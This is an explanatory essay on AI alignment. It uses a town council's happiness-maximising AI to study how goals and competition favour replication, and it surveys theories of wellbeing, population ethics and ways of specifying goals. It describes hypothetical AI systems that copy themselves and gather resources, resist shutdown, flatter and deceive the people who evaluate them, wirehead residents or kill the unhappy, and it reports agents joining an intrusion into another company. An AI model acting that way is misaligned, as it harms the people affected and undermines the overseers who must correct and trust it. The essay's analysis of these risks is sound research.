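# Specifying a future of human wellbeing when goals and competition favour replication

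## Three reasons a goal of happiness can become a goal of growth

Human happiness is one of the older test cases in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In 2002 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that future superintelligent machines should have human happiness as their goal, and the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later asked how such a machine would measure its success. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells Yudkowsky's worry that if the machine counted smiling faces, it could raise the count most efficiently by building smileys at the molecular level, out of whatever material was available, until they filled the universe. That outcome has two problems. Smiles are a bad measure of happiness, and a machine given the task of making people happier ends up manufacturing something in bulk. Growth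 of this kind has at least three separate causes, which call for different remedies.

### The town and the terms

Suppose the council of a town of 10,000 residents gives a very capable AI system a budget and wide powers, and tells it to raise the residents' happiness. Every resident rates their life from 0 to 10 once a year. The average is 6, so the town's total is 60,000 points, and the council writes the goal as "make the total as high as possible".

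The system is an *optimiser*, meaning that it searches for the actions that score highest on some goal. The *specification* is whatever defines a system's goal. Here it is the council's sentence and the survey, but it could also be a learned reward, a set of examples or a long document. The ratings are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the council really wants.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defines a *final goal* as one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* as one that it pursues as a means to a final goal. If the system takes the council literally, a high total is its final goal. Getting the bus company to run later buses is an instrumental goal, which the system will drop as soon as something else raises the total more easily.

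Proxies go wrong in many ways. But even if every rating is honest and accurate, the town can still end up with *replication*, which means making more copies of a system, a mind or a pattern.

### The literal route: the goal counts units

The ratings stop at 10, so the town's 10,000 current residents can never produce more than 100,000 points, which is 40,000 more than they produce now. Adding residents can raise the total past that limit. Another 90,000 people, no happier than the present average, would bring it to 600,000. If software minds can be happy (an open question) and they count as residents under the council's wording, a million of them at 10 would add ten million points, and they would need no houses.

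Growth here follows directly from the specification, because plans that produce more units of happiness score higher. The highest-scoring plan soon has little to do with the original residents. The extreme case is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource.

Switching from total to average happiness does not remove the incentive to add happy minds. If 990,000 software minds at 10 join the 10,000 residents at 6, the average rises to 9.96, though no resident is any happier.

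### The instrumental route: copies help

The council could fix its wording by counting only the 10,000 people now on the register and defining the score as the total of their ratings ten years from today. Newcomers would then add nothing to the score.

Now suppose the system has found a way to bring everyone to 10, but the improvement lasts only while the system is running. It runs in one data centre, which has a one-in-ten chance of failing permanently before the ten years are up. If it fails, ratings fall back to 6. The expected score is 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 60,000, or 96,000. A copy in a second data centre with the same, independent chance of failing cuts the chance of losing the system to one in a hundred and raises the expected score to 99,600. A third copy raises it to 99,960 and a fourth to 99,996. Each further copy adds less than the one before, but it always adds something.

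Here the system copies itself, although its goal does not mention copies. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this kind of reasoning well known with the example of a chess robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives two reasons for the copying. Copies protect against loss, especially if they are far apart, and for some goals several systems together achieve more than a single system. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) shortens the argument further: a system whose goal is good chess should try to copy itself if that means more good chess. The same argument fits the town if "good chess" is replaced with "high ratings".

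*Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. It holds even for goals that look modest. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Bostrom adds that it would do this only as long as no other action had a higher expected value. This condition matters a good deal in the town. If the price of a fourth data centre would buy 50 points' worth of home care for the elderly, the system pays for the home care instead.

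Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He points out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. The system wants data centres for the same kind of reason. Of the three routes, only the instrumental one involves an instrumental drive in this strict sense. On the literal route the system wants more units for their own sake, and on the remaining route no system needs to want copies at all.

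### The selection route: what gets copied becomes common

*Selection* is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common, whatever anyone intended. Suppose the system does well and councils across the country install it. Training has left small differences between copies, and one in a hundred tends to write rather flattering annual reports, which councils like. Through renewals and recommendations to neighbouring councils, a flattering copy leads to four contracts a year for every three from a plain copy.

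The odds of meeting a flattering copy therefore grow by a third each year. After 16 years the two versions are about equally common, and after 32 years 99 copies in a hundred are flattering. All of them have the same goal of resident happiness, and none has planned to spread.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that real AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for this process. Families of models replicate when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs. They also vary through training and compete for computing power, capital and attention. None of this requires an intention to reproduce. In the long run, such competition might favour pure replicators, agents that use all their resources to survive and copy themselves.

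This can happen even when humans control the copying. In the town example, people sign every contract, and flattery spreads because of which contracts they sign. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar result in a model where AI systems design their successors and humans decide which ones receive resources. If deceiving the human evaluators increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, discuss the distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, and open "ecosystem" settings. The councils are breeders in this sense, but they select poorly.

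Selection can also benefit people. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI family that spends part of its resources on helping people can outgrow its rivals if people restore the helpful systems first after a failure that hits many copies at once. The advantage disappears if people often misjudge which systems were helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

These results are about models, and people dispute how close the real world is to them. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks proponents of this view exaggerate how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer him in part with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious harm. This principle is a reason to prepare, but it is not evidence that the danger is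 close.

### Why a remedy for one route can leave the others open

The register of 10,000 names already gave one example. It removed every reason to create new residents, but the second data centre was still worth 3,600 points.

So the council might deduct 5,000 points for each data centre beyond the first. With the register in place, even a second copy of the system would then lower the total score. But if the council added the same deduction to the original specification, which counted newcomers, the system could fill its single data centre with happy software minds and lose no points. A deduction of 1,000 points would have been too small even with the register, because a second copy would still have raised the score. Neither repair affects which version the next council installs, so flattering copies with both the register and the deduction built in can still spread.

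Conversely, strict audits before any council renews a contract might stop flattery from spreading, but they would do nothing about one system in one town whose specification rewards it for adding a million residents.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines whether alignment can survive in a population of agents whose preferences evolve, whereas much alignment work focuses on whether one system has the right goal. In the paper's stylised economy, each agent follows a written constitution. The population started out uniform but was free to drift, and alignment ultimately collapsed under both types of constitution. This result comes from one artificial economy, but it shows that good initial goals need not last.

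### Why a capable system need not care about people

Intelligence alone may not prevent this outcome. A system clever enough to run a town would probably infer that no resident wanted 990,000 software neighbours, but it might not act differently as a result. Alignment theorists base this concern on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

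Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis can hold even if Hume is wrong, as long as some possible agent has a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs might recommend. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, the town's system could explain perfectly why the residents would object to its plan and then carry the plan out, because nothing in the explanation changes the total.

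The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people sometimes make it sound. It concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a system a particular goal is easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend the modest claim that a hostile AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown that one is likely, which seems a fair complaint. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also separates a strong version, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any given environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing can exist in some environment. The council needs only a modest claim, such as the point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that training a system to be very good at reasoning from means to ends does not guarantee that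 it will value human welfare. If the council wants a system that cares about people, it has to build that in and then check that the system does care.

Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis, or at least how alignment theorists use it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that it holds only for "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to serve any given goal, whereas the machines that people fear would escape human control have "general" intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and ethics. A machine with that ability would presumably notice if its goal were bad.

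Häggström answers that a machine needs some standard to judge a new goal by, and the only one it has is its present goal. If the town's system considers giving up the ratings to preserve the local wetlands instead, it will judge both options by which leads to higher ratings, and so will nearly always keep the goal it has. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to ruin everything the system values unless it changes its goal, and he leaves some questions about objective moral truth unsettled. This reply rescues the argument from Müller and Cannon's objection. But when someone suggested to Häggström that a clever enough machine might simply see that another goal was better, he said that its original goal must then have been something else all along. That makes the stability of final goals close to a matter of definition, and it leaves open whether the systems that companies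 actually train have fixed final goals.

Heylighen thinks they do not. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of human writing) pick up human values along with human knowledge, and they choose each step because it is plausible in context. He says that if you ask one for a plan to maximise paperclip production, there is zero chance that it will suggest human flesh as raw material. This is a good reason not to picture today's systems as single-minded maximisers, but a much weaker reason to relax. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, so learned plausibility lets some harmful steps through. Heylighen also warns that forcing a strict numerical goal on a language model would bring back the old dangers, and the council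 wrote that kind of goal. He doubts that such a maximiser could get far, because it could never list every possible obstacle to its plans, but the town's system doesn't need a complete list to work out that a second data centre would be useful.

The council therefore has to start by choosing what wellbeing is and whose counts, since that decides whether creating new minds raises the score. It then has to convey the choice to the system. Next, it has to test whether the measure still tracks wellbeing when a strong optimiser maximises it, and whether the goal gives the system reasons to gather resources and copy itself. Because tests miss some problems, the council also needs to limit how far the system may go. A system that passes every test still has to compete with others whose makers were less careful.

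## Deciding what wellbeing is and whose counts

The council chose survey ratings because they are easy to collect. Before it can judge whether ratings are a good proxy, it has to decide what they are a proxy for, and the word "happiness" doesn't settle that. Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness could not just define it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", because the definition must ultimately be expressed in terms that a computer can calculate. The council could give a modern language model the word without a definition, but it would then be leaving the choice to whatever mixture of meanings the model picked up in training.

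### Pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, whose value does not depend entirely on what the person feels or wants. For most people, these theories lead to similar assessments, since people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. The assessments differ when a powerful system looks for the easiest way to score well on a measure of wellbeing.

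In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test moral theories by imagining an immensely powerful genie that takes every word literally and will enforce whatever principles a person gives it, throughout the universe and forever. This is a good way to find out what a definition has left out, though the test is deliberately harsh, because a real AI system might understand what people meant.

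If the principle is to maximise pleasure, Muehlhauser and Helm expect the genie to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. It would not help much if the council counted only human pleasure and defined it by brain activity. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscience that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that particular brain regions add to sensations, so the system could act on those regions until residents felt ecstatic while lying motionless on the ground. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) retells a similar example from Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent loop of bliss.

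Bostrom points out that an AI making hedonium would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require and take any computational shortcut that its own definition of pleasure permitted. If that definition were slightly wrong, the AI might run vast numbers of programs that feel nothing.

A council that finds this alarming might tell the system to minimise human suffering instead. Muehlhauser and Helm expect such a system to kill everyone painlessly, since that would end all human suffering. The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, thinks that people who prioritise reducing suffering have a reason to preserve humanity, because only humans or their successors could end the suffering of other animals. This is a good reason for a human to hold, but a poor safeguard for the town, because a system that could end animal suffering by itself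 would not need the residents to do so.

If wellbeing means having your desires satisfied, the easiest way to increase it is to change what people want. If half the town wants a bypass and the other half wants to keep the meadow, no plan can satisfy everyone. Individual residents also have desires that contradict each other. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a system that took its goal literally could get more satisfaction by rewiring people so that all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. It could also create new minds that are easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a mind whose only desire is that someone press a particular red button at least once. One press would permanently satisfy a million such minds. Some philosophers don't count desires that are unreasonable or that the person does not endorse on reflection. Shulman and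 Bostrom expect that designers could meet these requirements by giving digital minds ordinary desires for company, knowledge and achievement and then satisfying them in virtual reality.

The council could block the rewiring by counting only the desires that residents have today. But people don't reliably know what they want. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face they found more attractive, then sometimes handed over the other photograph by sleight of hand. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Counting only today's desires would also bind residents who later change their minds. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to count what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They admit that nobody knows which procedure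 would work this out, or how far different people would agree, so this is still more a research programme than a goal the council could use.

A system that takes its goals literally can satisfy each entry on a list with little effort, so having several entries adds less safety than it seems to. If the council measures friendship by weekly conversations, knowledge by correct answers and achievement by finished projects, the system can give every resident a chatbot companion, an earpiece that supplies the answers and an endless stream of easy puzzles. More demanding definitions would rule these out, but they would not ensure that the goods belong to human beings. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers might break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, and recombine them far more efficiently in digital minds, which could also pursue elaborate projects without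 ever losing motivation.

### Does losing one part of value ruin the rest?

Yudkowsky offers a general explanation for failures of this kind in *Value is Fragile*. He argues that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would leave the future with almost nothing worth having. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, but does not care whether the friend or discovery is real. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them (Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible). *Complexity of value*, an Alignment Forum entry, compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

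If each of five parts of a good life is marked between 0 and 1, a life with four parts at 1 and the fifth at 0 scores 4 out of 5 when the marks are added and 0 when they are multiplied. *Better Futures*, Forethought's series of essays on the long-term future, likewise discusses value as a product of factors when arguing that an excellent future is fragile. An advantage of multiplying is that if the council used it, the system would gain most by improving whichever part was lowest. But the formula protects only the listed parts, so an unlisted sixth part could fall to zero without changing the score.

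Yudkowsky's argument has limits. He accepts that some losses would do less damage, and he relies on earlier essays for much of the defence. His examples also involve a mind with enormous power over everything, whereas a system that only plans bus routes would do little damage if it had no concept of boredom.

Hedonists can reject the argument's premise. If only the quality of experience matters, a universe of hedonium has lost nothing of value, and the thousandth repetition of the best possible experience is as good as the first. Pearce suspects that people recoil from this mainly because they would not survive as themselves, so the bliss would not be theirs. Yet people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, even though they lose their sense of self during it. He asks whether anyone should want it to stop if it were far more intense and never had to end.

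*The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) offers an explanation of why people think they value things other than good feelings. People say that ice cream is great when they mean that eating it makes them feel good. A hedonist can say that people similarly credit friendship and discovery with a goodness that belongs to the feelings they produce.

Many people would answer no to Pearce's question, and neither argument shows that they are wrong. Someone who forgets themselves during a minute of ecstasy has not agreed to do so permanently. Even if the prospect of pleasure motivates every choice, it does not follow that only pleasure matters. Gómez-Emilsson also presents his premises as ones that must be accepted together, so the essay offers little to persuade a reader who doubts one of them.

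The council may not have to settle this dispute, because Pearce does not recommend hedonium for the foreseeable future. He thinks that even strict classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure over pain, must for now work towards what he calls gradients of intelligent bliss. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad events, and uniform pleasure removes the difference. A resident whose mood moves between 8 and 10 can still learn from a disappointment. For the longer term, Pearce suggests a compromise in which hedonium spreads only outside the region where people live. He expects that most people would not mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium. On his website, HedWeb, he offers a similar arrangement as a possible compromise between different kinds of utilitarians. His own view there is negative utilitarianism, which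 puts reducing suffering first. He says explicitly that this view does not oblige a superintelligence to replace a blissful civilisation with hedonium.

### Three ways of adding up a town

People can agree on how well each resident's life is going and still disagree about which plan is best. In the town, half the residents have a wellbeing score of 4 and half have a score of 8. Adding these scores only makes sense if 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and worse lives get negative scores.

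The system offers three plans. Plan A raises all 10,000 residents to wellbeing level 9. Plan B leaves them alone and runs a million simple digital minds at level 1. Plan C painlessly kills the less happy half and raises the others to level 10.

| | Total | Average | Total for present residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 60,000 | 6 | 60,000 |
| Plan A | 90,000 | 9 | 90,000 |
| Plan B | 1,060,000 | 1.05 | 60,000 |
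| Plan C | 50,000 | 10 | 50,000 |

Plan B is easily the best on the total view, although no resident gains anything from it. Plan C is the best on the average view. The killing alone would raise the average from 6 to 8, before any survivor became happier.

Counting only people who already exist selects Plan A, which is probably what the council had in mind. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". But suppose the system finds a version of Plan A that raises the residents to 9.1 by running a million digital minds at −5. The system would choose this version because the total for present residents rises to 91,000 and the digital minds' five million points of misery are left out. The strict view also causes problems in ordinary cases. It gives no reason to limit climate change for the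 sake of future generations, and it excludes a child born in the town next year, who would not be on the register.

Some philosophers instead hold an asymmetric view, on which there are strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no such reasons to create happy ones. This view would rule out creating the million minds at −5 without recommending Plan B. Shulman and Bostrom note that some versions also require people to make sure that the future as a whole is not worse than nothing. That requirement can still give a reason for growth. If misery elsewhere came to five million points, five million new minds at level 1 would offset it.

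The council might hope to balance the views with a mixed formula, say the total plus 10,000 times the average, which gives both parts equal weight at present. Plan A then scores 180,000 and Plan B about 1,070,000. As Eckersley (2019) explains in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, a weight that seems sensible for today's population stops making much difference once technology allows a far larger one.

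### Why every complete ranking has an ugly consequence

The best-known objection to the total view is the repugnant conclusion, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit. For any population of very happy people, there is a much larger population with lives barely worth living that has a higher total. In the town, 900,001 minds at 0.1 each would have a total a tenth of a point higher than Plan A's.

It is tempting to look for a better formula. Eckersley reports a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius which shows that any complete ranking of populations must have at least one of six unwelcome consequences:

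- the repugnant conclusion itself;
- adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people whose lives are good;
- an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total and a lower average;
- a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier;
- it can be bad to add people who are worse off than the rest, yet better to add a larger group who are worse off still;
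- no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person slipping from just above zero to just below it.

On the average view, adding people in torment can be better than adding people with good lives. Starting from Plan A, adding a million people at 8 would lower the average to about 8.0, whereas adding a hundred people in agony at −10 would lower it only to 8.8.

Arrhenius also has a simpler theorem with four conditions, and the town's numbers can illustrate how they conflict. The town again starts with 10,000 residents at 9.

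1. Raise them all to 9.5 and add a million newcomers at 0.5. Everyone already there gains, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the result is no worse than before.
2. Level things out so that all 1,010,000 are at 0.8. The total rises from 595,000 to 808,000 and the inequality disappears, so this seems at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 0.8 to 1. This is plainly better.
4. But a town of very happy people at 9 seems at least as good as any population at 1, however large.

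Anyone who accepts the first three judgements has to prefer the crowd at 1 to the town at 9, which contradicts the fourth. Each judgement is attractive on its own. The exact numbers do not matter much, since the second condition requires only that some large enough group of newcomers would make levelling acceptable.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Some philosophers respond by accepting one of the bad consequences, such as the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful AI system while people disagree so much about it. Learning the goal from human judgements does not avoid the problem, because a learned goal that ranks every outcome still has at least one of the bad consequences, and the people who supply the judgements have the same conflicting intuitions.

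He proposes to drop completeness and use a *partial ordering*, so that the system can rank some outcomes and treat others as not comparable. He proves that in a circle of judgements like the one above, at least two comparisons must be left undecided. If the council left only the fourth undecided, the first three would together still imply an answer to it.

Alternatively, the system can attach a probability to each comparison. Eckersley proves that when *n* judgements form a circle, at least one must have a chance of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. In the town example, the four judgements cannot all be right, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 100%. That chance cannot exceed the sum of the four separate chances of error, so they must add up to at least 100%. If the system is equally sure of each judgement, it can be at most 75% sure.

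The system can still act when some comparisons are left open. Plan A is better than doing nothing on the total, the average and the total for present residents, so the system can prefer it without deciding between the three views. The views conflict on Plan B, which lowers the average, and on Plan C, which lowers both totals. In such cases, Eckersley suggests that a system might ask for human supervision, look harder for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, though he concedes that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing while the council debates Plan B would do little harm, but doing nothing about the 5,000 residents whose wellbeing is 4 would leave them at that level.

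Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and there is reason for caution, because uncertainty about what is good does not by itself make resources less useful. For example, a system unsure whether to maximise total or average wellbeing can still conclude that a second data centre protects Plan A on either view.

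### Digital minds with stronger claims than ours

Plan B is easy to dislike because it has poor, simple minds at level 1. Shulman and Bostrom consider a harder case, in which digital minds have rich lives and get far more wellbeing from each unit of resources than humans can. They call such beings *super-beneficiaries*. Robert Nozick had imagined a "utility monster" of this kind as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build one, assuming suitable AI systems can be conscious.

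They give several reasons, and some hold on almost any theory of wellbeing. Software needs no house or food. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of life instead of one. Faster hardware might let a mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. This matters for the council's register because the extra life goes to a mind that already exists. If even one registered resident were digital, counting only present residents would no longer limit how much computing power the system could usefully gather.

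Hedonists can also argue that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers of digital minds could ignore that limit on pleasure. There is also no obvious reason why human-sized minds should produce the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources. If a mind that needs ten times the resources has only five times the wellbeing, the highest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, but if it has twenty times the wellbeing, a few giant minds produce more.

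*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims. The first is that one digital mind might benefit more from a resource than any human would. The second is that a great many digital minds might outweigh humans simply by being numerous. Easy copying supports only the second claim. The distinction matters to people who would give priority to one extraordinary individual but not to many individuals with small claims. It makes no difference on the total view.

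Once super-beneficiaries exist, the views that count only existing people no longer protect humans. A simple total view would then require humans to hand over everything they own, a conclusion most people reject. But ordinary rules could have much the same effect. If a million digital residents join the town and the council divides its fixed welfare budget equally, each payment falls to about 1% of what it was, which might support a digital mind but would not support a human. The new residents would also have 99% of the votes.

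Shulman and Bostrom propose sharing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as the best option. They suggest it may also be over 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human point of view, because a civilisation of digital minds could be so much richer than ours. Pearce's island of people in a universe of hedonium would divide resources in a similar way.

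The split's appeal depends heavily on that growth, because total resources have to increase ten-thousandfold before a 0.01% share equals what humans have today. In a town with a fixed budget, the same rule would be a disaster. The figures also cover only two points of view. Someone who judges by average wellbeing, or who thinks it wrong to create minds with a dominant claim on resources, may not find the split attractive.

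The bargain also has to last once humans are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve it, though they take seriously the worry that this amounts to manufacturing consent. They test any special rule by asking whether people would accept it for humans in the same position. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit the rate, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their duplicates. By this test, similar rules for digital minds would not be unfair merely because the minds are digital. The council would have to adopt these rules before it ran Plan B, because afterwards the 10,000 residents could no longer pass them alone.

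## Getting the goal into the system

Suppose the council settles on something like Plan A. It wants its present residents to live better lives, and it doesn't want a million new minds. It could train the system towards a target, let it infer the target from what residents do, tell it to work out what they would want on reflection, or train it on a written description of good conduct. With any of these methods, the system will have to extend what it learned to cases nobody mentioned, and it may do so in ways the council would hate.

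### Training a machine on signs of happiness

Hibbard's plan was more careful than the story of the molecular smileys suggests. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) reasonably objected that laws for robots are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more capable machines as a source of reward, so that those machines learned whatever behaviour made people happy. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so they could value a vaccination even though it makes a child cry today.

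He foresaw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, as in Plan C, so his model was a mother who values each of her children and focuses on the one who needs her. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine could earn the reward without any people. In a mailing-list exchange that Hibbard (2003) quotes, he predicted that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the goal, and that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace humans with them. In later versions the mannequins became smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard (2006) added, in a message to several mailing lists, that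 by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise expressions better than any human.

This argument misses the point of the objection. Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the AI is the code, so nobody hands it the code to check against what the programmers meant. Counting smileys seems foolish to the programmers because they compare the outcome with what they wanted, but the AI has no reason to make that comparison.

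Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, explains why labelled examples alone cannot close the gap. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. A category such as "smile" includes or excludes each image, so the number of possible categories is 2 to the power of that number. Any set of labelled images rules out some categories but leaves vastly many others. On a smaller scale, if training leaves out ten kinds of case, 1,024 rules agree on every training example and differ only on those ten. Which rule the system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another.

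People rarely notice the gap because they fill it with their own purposes. To someone who wants people to be happy, a molecular smiley is obviously not a smile. Someone sorting artworks might just as readily say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

A perfect recogniser would not have made the plan work either. A weak machine that counted only real human smiles would have to please people to get them, but a powerful one could wire their faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard proposed a design with two learning processes. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The other would learn to make them happy. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the machine could mass-produce things that it classified as people agreeing.

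In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepts part of the criticism, conceding that his 2001 plan might lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. His replacement separates learning from acting. One system watches people for a set period and builds a statistical model of them, but takes no other action. It cannot raise its score by reporting a false model, because the score depends only on observations already made. A second system then acts, comparing possible futures by asking the modelled people to rate each one from 0 to 1 and averaging their answers.

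The system's choice can depend on which version of the people gives the ratings. Suppose the town's system can open a better clinic, which residents would rate at 0.8 both before and after they have it, or distribute a drug that makes people rate everything at 1. If the residents' future selves give the ratings, the system chooses the drug. If it instead shows both futures to models of the residents as they are today, they might give the drug 0.1, and the system would choose the clinic. Hibbard therefore has models of present people give the ratings. This also helps with Plan C, because the list of people stays fixed. If half the residents rate their own deaths at 0 and the other half rate their bliss at 1, Plan C scores 0.5, well below the clinic's 0.8.

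Hibbard designed the system in two stages because learning human values requires powerful AI, which can't be made safe without already knowing those values. This solves the problem only if the first system can model every resident accurately. The modelled residents base their ratings on a simulated tour of the future produced by the second system, so the council has to trust that the tour is not misleading.

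### Inferring goals from behaviour

Besides asking people for ratings, developers can learn what people want through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the goal that would explain it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown values and had a skilled pilot fly. An AI then worked out the values from the pilot's flying and used them to fly the helicopter.

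Helping someone differs from imitating them. A system that sees a resident make coffee every morning should bring her coffee, not drink coffee itself. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, also known as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine work together for the same reward. That reward depends on what the human wants, which only the human knows.

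Suppose the system assigns equal probability to a resident wanting later buses and to her wanting a quiet street. Later buses are worth 10 points if she wants them and −10 if she wants quiet.

1. At 50% each way, running the buses has an expected value of 0.
2. For a cost of 1 point, the system can invite her to sign a petition for later buses. It believes that 80% of people who want the buses would sign, and 20% of those who want quiet.
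3. If she signs, the chance that she wants the buses rises to 80%, and running them is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. If she doesn't, the chance falls to 20% and the system leaves the timetable alone.
4. She will sign half the time, so asking first is worth 0.5 × 6 − 1, or 2 points.

A system designed to do what the resident wants, but unsure what that is, therefore has a reason to ask her. That reason weakens as the system becomes more confident. If it had started out 95% sure that she wanted the buses, running them at once would be worth 9 points, and asking would lose a point because neither answer would change the decision. The resident also has a reason to behave differently in this game, because her best move may be to teach the system, as a cook slows down a step for an apprentice.

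According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has two doubts about relying on this for a superintelligence: nobody knows how to do it at all, and even someone who could would not know how to do it correctly.

In the bus example, the system needed to know how often people with each wish would sign. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a system cannot learn this kind of thing from behaviour alone, because what a person does depends both on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions. Suppose a resident buys a scratch card every morning. She may love the thrill and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate gambling and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing at all and buy the cards from habit. All three explanations can fit everything she ever does,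 so watching her for longer will not show which is true. Yet the system should bring her scratch cards if the first is true and keep them away from her if the second is.

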